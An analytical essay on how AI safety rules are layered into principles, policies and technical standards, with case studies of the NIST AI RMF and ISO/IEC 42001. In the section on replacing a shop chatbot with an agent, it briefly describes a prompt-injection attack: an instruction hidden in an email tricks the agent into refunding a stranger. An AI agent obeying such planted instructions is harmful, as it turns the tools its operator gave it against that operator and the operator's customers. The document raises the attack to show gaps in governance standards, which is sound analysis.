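# Principles, policies and technical standards in AI safety: which rules last as models change, and how to revise them

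## The three layers and the reasons for separating them

AI safety rules are the laws, published company policies and technical documents through which governments and developers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, which passed in May 2024; the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organisations follow voluntarily; and the safety frameworks in which developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their most capable models. All of these rules are hard to make both precise and lasting. A legislature can take years to amend a statute, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time. A rule precise enough to enforce may be out of date before anyone enforces it, but making it vaguer so that it lasts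 may leave it unclear what the rule requires.

The usual approach is to split AI safety rules into three layers that can be revised at different rates. A principle states what developers must achieve or avoid, but not how to do it or measure it. A policy sets out who must decide or act, when, and what follows from a given finding. A technical standard is a checkable specification, such as a test, a number, a control or a security level. Principles are meant to stay fixed and policies to change rarely, while specialists update technical standards as often as the models require.

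### One concern in three layers

A principle might be that AI systems must not give meaningful help to people who want to build biological weapons. This applies as well to the chatbots of 2022 as to current models, and it will probably not need amending for a long time. But it is not much use to an engineer who has just trained a model and wants to know whether the company may release it.

A policy would give the engineer an answer. It might require the developer's safety team to test the model's knowledge of biology before each release. If the model could help a person with basic scientific training make a weapon, the chief executive would have to hold back the release until the company had a working misuse filter and better protection for the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). That ability is a capability threshold, and the filter and the protection are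 safeguards. The whole promise is an if-then commitment, the form Anthropic adopted in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023.

The phrase "could guide" still needs a definition, which the technical standard supplies. To use invented numbers, the standard might consist of 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, a rule that any score above 60 per cent crosses the threshold, and a filter that stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests in a fixed test set. If biologists later find the questions too easy, the developer can replace them with a supervised exercise without changing the policy. This flexibility is useful, but it is also dangerous. The developer could raise the cut-off from 60 to 80 per cent and release models it would previously have held back, without changing the policy or the principle.

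Real documents mix the layers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer's policy of this kind typically contains: capability thresholds, a commitment to test for dangerous capabilities, a protocol setting out safeguards for each finding, and a commitment to pause if the developer cannot implement them. The commitment to pause is plainly policy, but the protocol may describe safeguards precisely enough to be a technical standard.

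### Why a document's name is a poor guide

Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, sorts AI governance instruments by what they do rather than by their titles. The paper groups NIST's "Framework" with organisational process standards, alongside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It groups Microsoft's "Responsible AI Standard" with companies' internal frameworks, alongside Google's AI "Principles". Schiff warns that the boundaries between categories are porous, and that a voluntary text can change category once a law refers to it.

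*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, such as common interfaces and uniform safety tests, from management standards, which set structures and processes inside an organisation. Much of a management standard is policy, because it specifies who reviews what and when.

Other schemes sort whole documents into layers. *Decoding AI Governance*, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, puts multilateral declarations of shared values at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed industry standards at the bottom. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The stack is useful for finding gaps and overlaps, but it is too coarse to show which commitments last, because a single law may hold a principle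 in one article and a numerical limit in the next. Participants in the expert discussion that the paper summarises also pointed out that a layer may not function in practice as intended. It is therefore safer to classify each statement separately, whatever type of document it appears in.

The word "standard" can also cause confusion because in legal theory it means an open-ended norm, nearly the opposite of a technical standard. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard in this sense, while a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Schuett and colleagues use the same pair of examples but call the first a principle.

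### What precision costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic account of the choice between precise rules and open-ended norms, treats it as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a precise rule before anyone acts, while judges and officials do it for an open-ended norm afterwards, case by case. To set a speed limit, lawmakers have to study roads, cars and accidents first, but drivers then only have to check the speedometer. A law that says "drive at a reasonable speed" is quick to write, but every driver and every judge has to repeat part of that study. A precise rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, and the extra work is worthwhile only if people apply the rule often enough before it goes out of date.

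Suppose a precise rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour each time somebody applies it, while an open-ended norm takes 20 hours to write and 3 to apply. After *n* decisions, the rule has taken 100 + *n* hours and the norm 20 + 3*n*. The norm takes less time in total until the 40th decision, when the two are equal, and the rule takes less after that.

Faster change affects this result because each version of the rule applies to fewer decisions. If regulators and developers make 20 such decisions a year, a rule has to last two years to recover its drafting cost. If new models make it useless after one year, it will have cost 120 for 20 decisions, compared with 80 for the norm. The gap grows over a longer period, because the norm usually survives the change and only has to be drafted once. The table compares the two over six years and 120 decisions.

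| How long each version of the rule lasts | Versions in six years | Total cost of precise rules | Total cost of one open-ended norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 | 220 | 380 |
| 3 years | 2 | 320 | 380 |
| 2 years | 3 | 420 | 380 |
| 1 year | 6 | 720 | 380 |

A two-year rule, which just broke even before, now loses. In the long run each version has to serve 50 decisions instead of 40.

Layering also makes economic sense on the same numbers. If the drafters put everything likely to go out of date into an annex, and a new annex costs 30 where a whole new rule costs 100, yearly revision comes to 100 + (5 × 30) + 120 = 370, slightly less than the norm. A precise rule can therefore be economical even under fast change, provided the part that changes costs little to replace. In practice, that cost depends on who has to agree to the replacement. A company can rewrite an internal test in a week,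 whereas a standards body that works by consensus may take years.

This arithmetic includes the work of drafting and deciding but leaves out the harm done by wrong decisions. A precise rule can catch harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct. But Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. The arithmetic also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. A developer normally knows far better than a regulator how expensive a safeguard would be, and under an open-ended norm it can argue that the cheap safeguard was the reasonable one. Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. For example, a ban on all models above a certain size would be a precise rule but a very simple one.

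### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and replace them with more specific rules as good practice emerges. Their main reason is that regulators who know too little will probably write the wrong detailed rules. In 2024, the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices were still new. AI companies had most of the relevant expertise, as well as information about their models that outsiders could not see.

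One of their examples of a specific rule shows how quickly that can happen. It would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings steer the model. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they cite research suggesting that a different technique, which works on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour, may be better at making the model refuse harmful requests. A law that named the goal instead of holding developers to the older method would have left them free to switch and given them some reason to look for the better technique.

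Schuett and colleagues recommend principles only for some requirements. They think regulators can already specify others, such as which categories of information developers should report about their models. For capability thresholds and the tests behind them, they would have the law specify only that a developer must have a policy, what it is for and roughly what it must contain. In the biological weapons example, the developer would choose the questions and the cut-off, and the regulator would judge whether the choice was good enough.

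Principles alone are hard to enforce. An inspector can quickly establish whether a company ran a named test, but the company's lawyers can dispute for years whether a model is "safe". Schuett and colleagues concede that compliance with principles is harder to verify, that enforcement usually costs more, and that letting companies interpret the principles can leave gaps in accountability. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which makes those gaps worse.

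They reply that close supervision can make up for vague text. Regulators would have powers to obtain information and to investigate. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might sit permanently in the developers' offices. Outside parties would test models for dangerous capabilities and audit whether companies follow their own policies. Officials would have discretion to correct a practice that violates the principle. They argue that this is feasible because judging whether a safeguard is adequate is much easier than specifying one from scratch.

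The argument depends on that last claim, which is plausible. A competent reader can, for example, find the hole in a proof she could not have written. But regulators would need similar competence, and Schuett and colleagues describe them as short of both expertise and information, which is why they also recommend urgently building regulatory capacity. Without that capacity, a principles-first law leaves each company to decide what the principle means, which is hard to distinguish from self-regulation. Precise rules would not remove the problem of incentives, though, because companies can game them, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Schuett and colleagues leave open whether untrustworthy developers are a reason for more rules or for fewer.

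Regulation can also move from rules to principles. US nuclear regulators started with specific requirements for power plants, but these failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the US military had developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did. The right order may therefore depend on who has the expertise at the start.

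### Two ways to lose force

Supervision of any kind presupposes that there is still a commitment worth supervising. A commitment can lose its force, or decay, in two ways.

Weakening is a change of text that removes a commitment or makes it narrower, softer or easier to meet. If the developer in the example replaces "we will hold back the release" with "we will consider holding back the release", it has weakened its policy. A standard can become obsolete without any change to its text. The 200 troubleshooting questions may have been a fair test of a chatbot that only answers questions. But if a later model can also search the literature, run design software and order materials, the same test with the same cut-off no longer measures what the model can help someone do.

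The remedies for weakening and obsolescence conflict, because making a text hard to change protects it from being weakened but also makes it harder to update. Weakening is also easier to spot. Anyone can find a weakened sentence by comparing two versions of a document, but recognizing an obsolete one requires knowing what current models can do. Often a single revision both updates a text and weakens it. For example, a developer might replace obsolete test questions with a harder, more realistic exercise but also set a more lenient cut-off, and its announcement will probably mention only the exercise.

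### The layering hypothesis

Separating the layers is meant to resolve this conflict by making some statements hard to change and others easy. The hypothesis is that upper layers stay stable because changes can be made in the lower ones. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise proposed such an arrangement for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Governments and companies would agree broadly that somebody must define in advance which high-risk actions an agent may not take, but the list of actions could vary over time and by technology and jurisdiction.

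The general literature offers some support for the hypothesis. Schuett and colleagues hold that principles need less frequent updating than rules, and Mueller and Yoo observe that technically detailed specifications are more likely to become obsolete. If the hypothesis holds for AI safety, tests, numbers and controls should change a lot between successive versions of a law or safety framework, the duties to test and to act on the result should change a little, and the aims should hardly change.

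That pattern would still not prove much, because a principle that constrains nobody can also last, as nobody has a reason to change it. Mueller and Yoo complain that abstract principles alone give little guidance on how developers should build or use AI systems. So it matters whether the lower layers exist. The EU AI Act, for example, relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write to support a law. If the technical detail for a duty arrives years late, there is no lower layer to revise in the meantime when something changes. The direction in which the lower layers change also matters, because a developer can keep a principle word for word but strip it of its effect by loosening the cut-offs.

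The hypothesis looks weakest for policies, the middle layer. Keeping a principle costs a company almost nothing, and changing a test costs it little. But keeping a promise to hold back a finished model can cost it a great deal of money, especially when competitors release theirs anyway, and better tests won't reduce that cost.

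## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the first version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), required by the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, on 26 January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems, so the same text has to serve both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains a frontier model. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST's timeline lists a request for information in July 2021, followed by a concept paper and two drafts.

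### From characteristics to suggested actions

At its most general level, the framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should give valid results reliably, avoid endangering people, and withstand attacks and failures. The organisation behind it should be open about it and answerable for what it does, and people should be able to understand how it reaches its outputs. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. These principles can conflict, and they do not settle, for example, how much accuracy a company may give up to make a model easier to explain. NIST listed guidance on such tradeoffs as future work in the roadmap that accompanies the framework.

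The framework places four functions below the characteristics. Govern covers the organisation's rules, roles and culture, and applies to the other three functions. The organisation works out what a system is for and what could go wrong under Map, tests and tracks those risks under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. NIST divides the functions into categories and then subcategories. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 subcategories. Most describe an outcome that an organisation should achieve. The subcategories belong mainly to the policy layer because they concern who reviews what, and when.

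Measure 2.6, for example, deals with safety. The organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks identified under Map, and shows that the system is safe to deploy and can fail safely. It also checks that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, suggests ways to reach this outcome, such as stress-testing the system under likely scenarios and beyond its known limits, with help from experts in the field where people will use it.

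NIST does not specify a particular stress test, pass mark or level of risk tolerance, and guidance on setting a reasonable tolerance is another item on the roadmap. NIST tells users that the Playbook is not a checklist and that they may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. In the earlier biological weapons example, one developer could set the cut-off at 60 per cent and another at 80, and both could satisfy Measure 2.6 because each would be keeping to a tolerance it chose itself.

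Profiles adapt the framework to a particular use. A profile might apply the four functions to a sector such as hiring or to a technology such as large language models, or compare an organisation's current practice with the practice it wants. NIST encouraged organisations to write their own profiles. The AI RMF therefore contains principles and a good deal of policy, but offers advice instead of technical standards.

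### Planned and actual revision

NIST expected to revise both the framework and its Playbook. Under the 2023 text, a major revision would change version 1.0 to 2.0, and a minor one would change it to 1.1. A Version Control Table would date and describe every change. NIST also planned frequent updates to the Playbook, and had said before the release that there would never be a "final version" of it.

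| Plan in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number each revision of the core text 1.1, 1.2 or 2.0 | The core text is still version 1.0 |
| Update the Playbook about twice a year | NIST logged its last update in August 2023 |
| Hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028 | The deadline has not arrived, but a revision is under way for another reason |

NIST's *Playbook Audit Log* records no updates after August 2023. In March of that year, NIST added to or adapted the suggested actions for 19 subcategories, including Measure 2.6. In August it added search tags, a section for documents that compare the framework with others, and a PDF version, and it changed some formatting. At two updates a year, NIST should have made about six more by August 2026.

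That month, the Playbook's page still carried NIST's promise of updates about twice a year, below a notice that NIST would update the Playbook after revising the framework. This defeats the purpose of layering, which is to let NIST update the detailed advice without first revising the core text. The White House instruction that prompted the revision cannot have started the delay, though, because NIST had already gone almost two years without updating the Playbook.

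### New documents in place of new versions

NIST dealt with new technology by writing separate documents. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before the framework came out, and little in the 2023 text deals specifically with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NIST to fill this gap. NIST published its generative AI profile on 26 July 2024. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions, which are matched to the framework's subcategories. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a planned profile on critical infrastructure.

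NIST published more technical work outside the AI RMF's structure. Its *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, follows the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. In August 2026 NIST released a draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method with which organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on uniform tests. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which concentrates on AI agents and has the year of the edition in its document number.

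This is a sensible way to update a text that hundreds of organisations helped to write. NIST can publish a draft on attacks against agents without first getting agreement about everything else, and existing citations of numbered subcategories stay correct. But users have to find and combine the documents themselves, and NIST can keep adding more without checking whether the core still fits current systems.

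An online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, compares the framework with a list of security risks from AI agents and finds that it covers missing guardrails only in part and rogue agents not at all. This is one guide's judgement, and a defender of the framework could correctly reply that Measure 2.6 applies to a rogue agent as it does to any other unsafe system. But that doesn't much help an engineer who has just given an agent access to the company's servers and needs to know what to test, because nothing in the measure is specific to such agents.

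### The 2025 instruction

Political pressure finally led NIST to reopen the framework's core text. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST repeats this instruction in the notice above its online copy and gives no other reason for the revision.

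Some of the affected wording is in the subcategories themselves. Govern 3 gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. One of its subcategories calls for a team with varied demographics, disciplines and experience to inform decisions about those risks. The first draft, from 2022, had a similar passage, according to a comparison chart by BSA, a software industry group. Measure 2.12 recommends that organisations assess the environmental impact of training and running models, and NIST may decide that this comes under climate change. The generative AI profile covers misinformation, so NIST may have to edit it too.

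Removing the call for a varied team would weaken the framework in the sense used here, because organizations would be asked to do less. It would not be a response to obsolescence, because the views for and against it don't depend on what models can do. Supporters may think that such references never belonged in a technical agency's guidance, while opponents may think that a varied team is more likely to notice when a system fails some of its users.

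Putting tests in a lower-layer document helps a principle survive progress in AI, but does not protect it from a government that disagrees with it. Statements of values would be an obvious target for such a government, and they sit mostly in the upper layers. The White House could also order a revision of the AI RMF without a vote in Congress, because NIST is part of the executive branch. NIST's revision rules do little to prevent this, since they cover how to number and record a change but not who may demand one or on what grounds.

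The episode also suggests that a text won't necessarily last just because nobody has to follow it. Govern 3 is voluntary, but its wording was still a reason to change it.

Politics had also shaped the generative AI profile, since NIST wrote it on a president's order. But in that case the technology had changed first, and the order led NIST to add advice about it.

A second political change of wording followed on 29 September 2026, when the White House announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026), the order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not rewrite existing documents. For now, the new term refers to the same systems as the legal definition of AI. By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*,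 but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, which may well change in the next version.

### Where the revision stands

In June 2026, NIST's main page for the framework said that version 1.0 was still being revised, and the only related release it listed for April was the concept note on critical infrastructure. In late August, a notice above the online text still said that a revised version was in progress. These pages contradict several blogs, which report that NIST published version 2.0 in April 2026. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* even describes its contents, including new material on the security of model supply chains.

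The evidence for the autumn is less direct but consistent with this. Saxton, who maintains a set of controls for organisations adopting AI, checked them against version 1.0 as late as 10 November. So version 1.0 appears to still be the current text, 16 months after the White House asked for changes.

NIST has not explained the delay, though it did carry out other work from the same Action Plan. More than 400 people attended its workshop on SI incident management in May, and NIST published the findings in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Deleting a few references should not take 16 months, so NIST may be preparing a larger revision or may have given this one a low priority.

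### Does a framework without numbers bind anyone?

A sceptic could say that the AI RMF has lasted because it requires so little. Organisations choose their own tests and risk tolerances, so Measure 2.6 cannot go out of date in the way that a set of 200 biology questions can. NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore the framework or certify those that follow it, whereas organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

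The usual reply is that laws and contracts give the framework force. Texas, for example, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave similar weight to the latest version of the AI RMF itself. These provisions give companies a reason to follow NIST's text and to keep records showing that they did.

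When a state law refers to the latest version of the NIST framework, any passage that NIST deletes also drops out of the state's benchmark, without a vote in the state legislature. Referring to a fixed version would prevent this, but the law would then miss useful updates.

Referring to the framework in a law does not make it more precise, however. A court would have to decide what substantial compliance means when users of the guidance may follow as few of its suggestions as they like. In Kaplow's terms, the law would have adopted an open-ended norm, and two companies with very different risk tolerances might both qualify for the defence.

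When the generative AI profile was still a draft, National Law Review (2024) advised company lawyers to take it into account in internal policies and when vetting AI vendors. A buyer could go further and turn Measure 2.6 into a contract clause that names a test and the pass mark a supplier must meet. Guidance can also affect companies that never agreed to follow it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

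Other organisations have started to write the detailed guidance that the AI RMF lacks. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025) links parts of the AI RMF to specific security controls. It matches the first Govern category, which covers having risk policies in place, with a control on publishing cybersecurity and data protection documents, but classes the two as overlapping, not equivalent. Saxton finds that his own controls meet 47 of the framework's 72 subcategories directly and 25 in part. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, with illustrative risk tiers.

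The reply to the sceptic is therefore only partly right. A statute or a contract can give an organisation a strong reason to use the AI RMF, but whoever writes the clause or the control decides how strict the requirement is. They can also loosen it later without any change to NIST's text.

### Effects on practice

Whether the framework makes AI systems safer is largely unknown. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF*, a chapter of the 2023 text, leaves evaluation to future work and encourages users to assess their own results in the meantime. NIST predicts that users will benefit from, among other things, explicit procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system and better records of the outcome. NIST's roadmap makes measuring effectiveness a priority, but according to the roadmap, NIST's involvement in any of the work will depend partly on resources.

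Laws and control lists refer to the AI RMF, but that is not evidence that any developer has held back a model because of it. To find out, researchers would need to compare release decisions before and after a company adopted the framework, or at similar companies with and without it, and companies seldom publish such decisions in enough detail. The framework probably helps organisations most when they previously had no process for managing AI risk. A frontier developer that already tests its models before release would learn less from it, because the hard question for such a developer is how much risk to accept, and NIST leaves that to the developer.

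## ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard

Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that outside auditors can certify an organisation against. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI.

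### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), they follow the plan-do-check-act cycle and have the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security.

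Clauses 4 to 7 deal with planning. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover, adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides staff and money. It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable and designs a risk assessment that compares each risk with those criteria. It also designs an impact assessment, which considers how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The organisation uses the results in its risk assessment.

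Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out these assessments and deal with the risks it finds. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and have top management review the whole system at planned intervals. When something goes wrong, clause 10 requires it to correct the problem and consider whether the same cause could lead to other problems.

Annex A adds 38 reference controls. A control is any measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its present level. The controls cover AI policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most are a single sentence. Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires the organisation to define how it will test a system and specify the test criteria. Annex B gives a page or so of guidance on the longer ones.

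An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against the annex in case it has missed any, and adds others if necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or leaving out controls. A company that only buys finished systems could, for instance, leave out the control on documenting design and development. A designated manager has to approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

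### Mostly policy

Like other management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly policy and seldom gives a test or a number. Clause 6.1.1 requires an organization to have criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't supply any. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, what counts as high or unacceptable risk under the standard depends on context, contract or law.

Annex B comes closest to a technical standard in its guidance on monitoring. It leaves the organisation to choose a performance measure and set the value it expects the system to reach, and suggests an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, as one possible measure.

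The developer in the biological weapons example could therefore raise its cut-off from 60 to 80 per cent and keep its certificate. But it would have to do more than the NIST framework requires. Clause 7.5.3 requires control over changes to documents, and a manager would have to accept any additional risk, so there should be a dated record of the new cut-off and of who approved the risk. Outsiders might never see this record, because the organisation only has to show its controls to interested parties "as appropriate".

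### Replacing a chatbot with an agent

Suppose an online shop with a certified management system has a chatbot that answers customers' questions. It wants to replace the chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds, change deliveries in a courier's system and email suppliers. The table shows the main provisions that apply, assuming the shop has adopted the relevant Annex A controls.

| Provision | What the shop has to do | What the shop decides for itself |
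|---|---|---|
| Clause 8.2 | Reassess the risks when it proposes a significant change | Which changes are significant, and which risks are acceptable |
| Clause 8.4 | Assess the impact on customers and others | How serious an impact it will tolerate |
| Clauses 8.3 and 6.1.3 | Choose controls for new risks, revise the statement of applicability and have a manager accept the remaining risk | The controls and the remaining risk |
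| Controls A.6.2.2 and A.6.2.4 | Write requirements for the agent and define tests | The tests, the number of runs and the pass mark |
| Control A.6.2.5 | Make sure the agent meets the release requirements | The release requirements |
| Controls A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 | Monitor the agent and log events while it is in use | What counts as a failure and how quickly to stop the agent |

The shop could try to avoid all this by calling the change insignificant, since the clauses don't define the word. But Annex B lists a significant change in the level of automation among the circumstances that may call for an impact assessment, and Annex C lists the level of automation as a source of risk. An auditor would have good grounds to object if the shop ignored both. The shop might have a better argument under clause 8.2, which requires assessments at planned intervals "or" when significant changes occur.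 If its next annual review is in ten months, it could argue that the review is enough.

ISO/IEC 42005, later guidance on impact assessment, weakens that argument. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the guidance calls for assessments at design, at deployment and whenever something significant changes, such as how people use the system.

A proper reassessment would find risks that the chatbot did not pose. When the chatbot misread a message, it gave a wrong answer that the customer might notice, but an agent that misreads one can send money to the wrong person. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an email to trick the agent into refunding a stranger. Annex B's examples of AI-specific security threats are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, none of which describes this attack. The list is open-ended, so the shop still has to look for other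 threats, but the text gives little guidance on how to find them.

ISO/IEC 42001 also does not specify how large a refund a shop's AI agent may issue alone or which actions need a person's approval. One shop might require approval for refunds above €50 and test the agent 1,000 times before release, while another might set the limit at €5,000 and run 20 tests. Both could be certified if each followed its own documented criteria.

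*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this gap structural, because a management system governs an organisation's processes, while a check on each action is a property of the AI system itself. It also scores six regulatory regimes from 0 to 3 on how far they reach each part of an AI system. The average for the agent layer was 0.3, with four of the six regimes scoring zero there. The scores are the authors' own reading of the texts.

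The diagnosis is mostly right, but the shop can add a limit on refunds to its statement of applicability as its own control. An auditor could then check whether the limit works and whether staff apply it. The standard can therefore make a technical limit auditable, but only if the company chooses to set one.

### How ISO revises its standards

ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, when national standards bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The review of ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due by about the end of 2028. ISO can also amend part of the text or prepare a new edition before then.

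A committee of experts first has to reach consensus on a draft of a new edition. At least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote must then approve it, and a confirmation vote on the final draft has to meet the same threshold (ISO, 2026). Certified organisations usually get a transition period, often three years, to adapt to the new text.

If ISO started a new edition at the end of 2028 and took three years to finish it, and certified companies then had three years to switch, some could rely on the 2023 text until the end of 2034. This scenario is slow but not absurd. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) set out the AI standards committee's plans in September 2025. The committee's working group for foundational standards, which include ISO/IEC 42001, planned to consider "possible revision of existing body of work" on a 36-month horizon, without naming a particular standard.

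The requirements have not changed so far. The European standards body CEN approved the text as a European standard on 13 March 2026, without modification according to the notice reproduced in iTeh's *Information technology*. National bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it. BSI, the British standards body, offers refunds to customers who already own the 2023 version and bought the 2026 one by mistake. Approval as a European standard does not by itself bring a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance.

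Like NIST, ISO has met new needs by publishing separate documents. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, appeared in May 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, followed in July. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee had 61 projects under way by September 2025, including guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 and a series of standards on testing AI.

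The test standards could supply the technical detail that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, but they are years away. The plan set a 36-month horizon for a standard on testing machine-learning systems that do not keep learning during use. It set a horizon of five years or more for a standard on testing systems that do keep learning, and for a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

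ISO also controls how changes in one document affect another. Clause 2 of ISO/IEC 42001 relies on the definitions in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's AI vocabulary, and specifies that only that edition applies. Work on a second amendment to the vocabulary began in October 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2* lists similar work on a related standard.

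ISO/IEC 42001 refers to a dated edition of its vocabulary, published in July 2022, so new definitions will not automatically enter the standard. By contrast, the state laws that refer to the latest NIST text adopt its changes automatically. The dated reference protects the standard from changes its drafters have not considered, but it also ties a text about current AI to definitions published four months before ChatGPT.

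### The precedent of ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know which of its parts will last. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, has the same clause structure and its own Annex A of controls, but a longer history. ISO has published three editions, in 2005, 2013 and 2022.

In the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, ISO merged many controls and added 11 new ones, including one on cloud services. The total fell from 114 controls in 14 groups to 93 in four. The management clauses changed little. The main addition was a short clause, also found in ISO/IEC 42001, that requires organisations to plan changes to the management system. Companies had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new edition.

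This fits the layering hypothesis well. Technology and attacks had changed a great deal in nine years, and ISO mostly revised the control list, leaving the duties to assess risks, audit and correct mistakes much the same. It also worked in a sensible order, first updating ISO/IEC 27002, the separate guidance on the controls, in February 2022, and then bringing the control list in ISO/IEC 27001 into line with it in October.

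ISO/IEC 42001 includes its implementation guidance in Annex B rather than in a separate document. If ISO wants the examples of security threats to include an agent that follows hidden instructions, it has to amend the standard or put the advice in another document.

The precedent also shows how slow this form of layering can be. Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006, but ISO/IEC 27001 had no dedicated control for it until 2022. ISO published separate cloud security guidance that companies could follow in the meantime, but not until 2015, nine years after Amazon's launch.

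The management clauses have not always been stable either. ISO restructured them in 2013 to match a common template for its management standards. The template now discourages changes to any single standard, because its clauses would no longer match the others. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) counts the shared structure as an advantage, since a company that already has an information security system can add an AI one with little effort. The clauses are therefore stable partly because they are standardised, and their stability is only weak evidence that their content is right.

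ISO can still change the template for every management standard at once, and not only for technical reasons. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to determine whether climate change is relevant to them. In February 2024, ISO amended ISO/IEC 27001 and many other management standards to include the same requirement. The White House ordered NIST to remove its references to climate change. No single government could order ISO to remove the requirement, but a large enough group of national bodies could vote to do so.

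### What a certificate proves

Critics object that a certificate shows only that a process exists, not that a model is safe. Their description is correct. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a method for judging AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, notes that auditors determine whether an organisation's management system meets the requirements, and do not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure.

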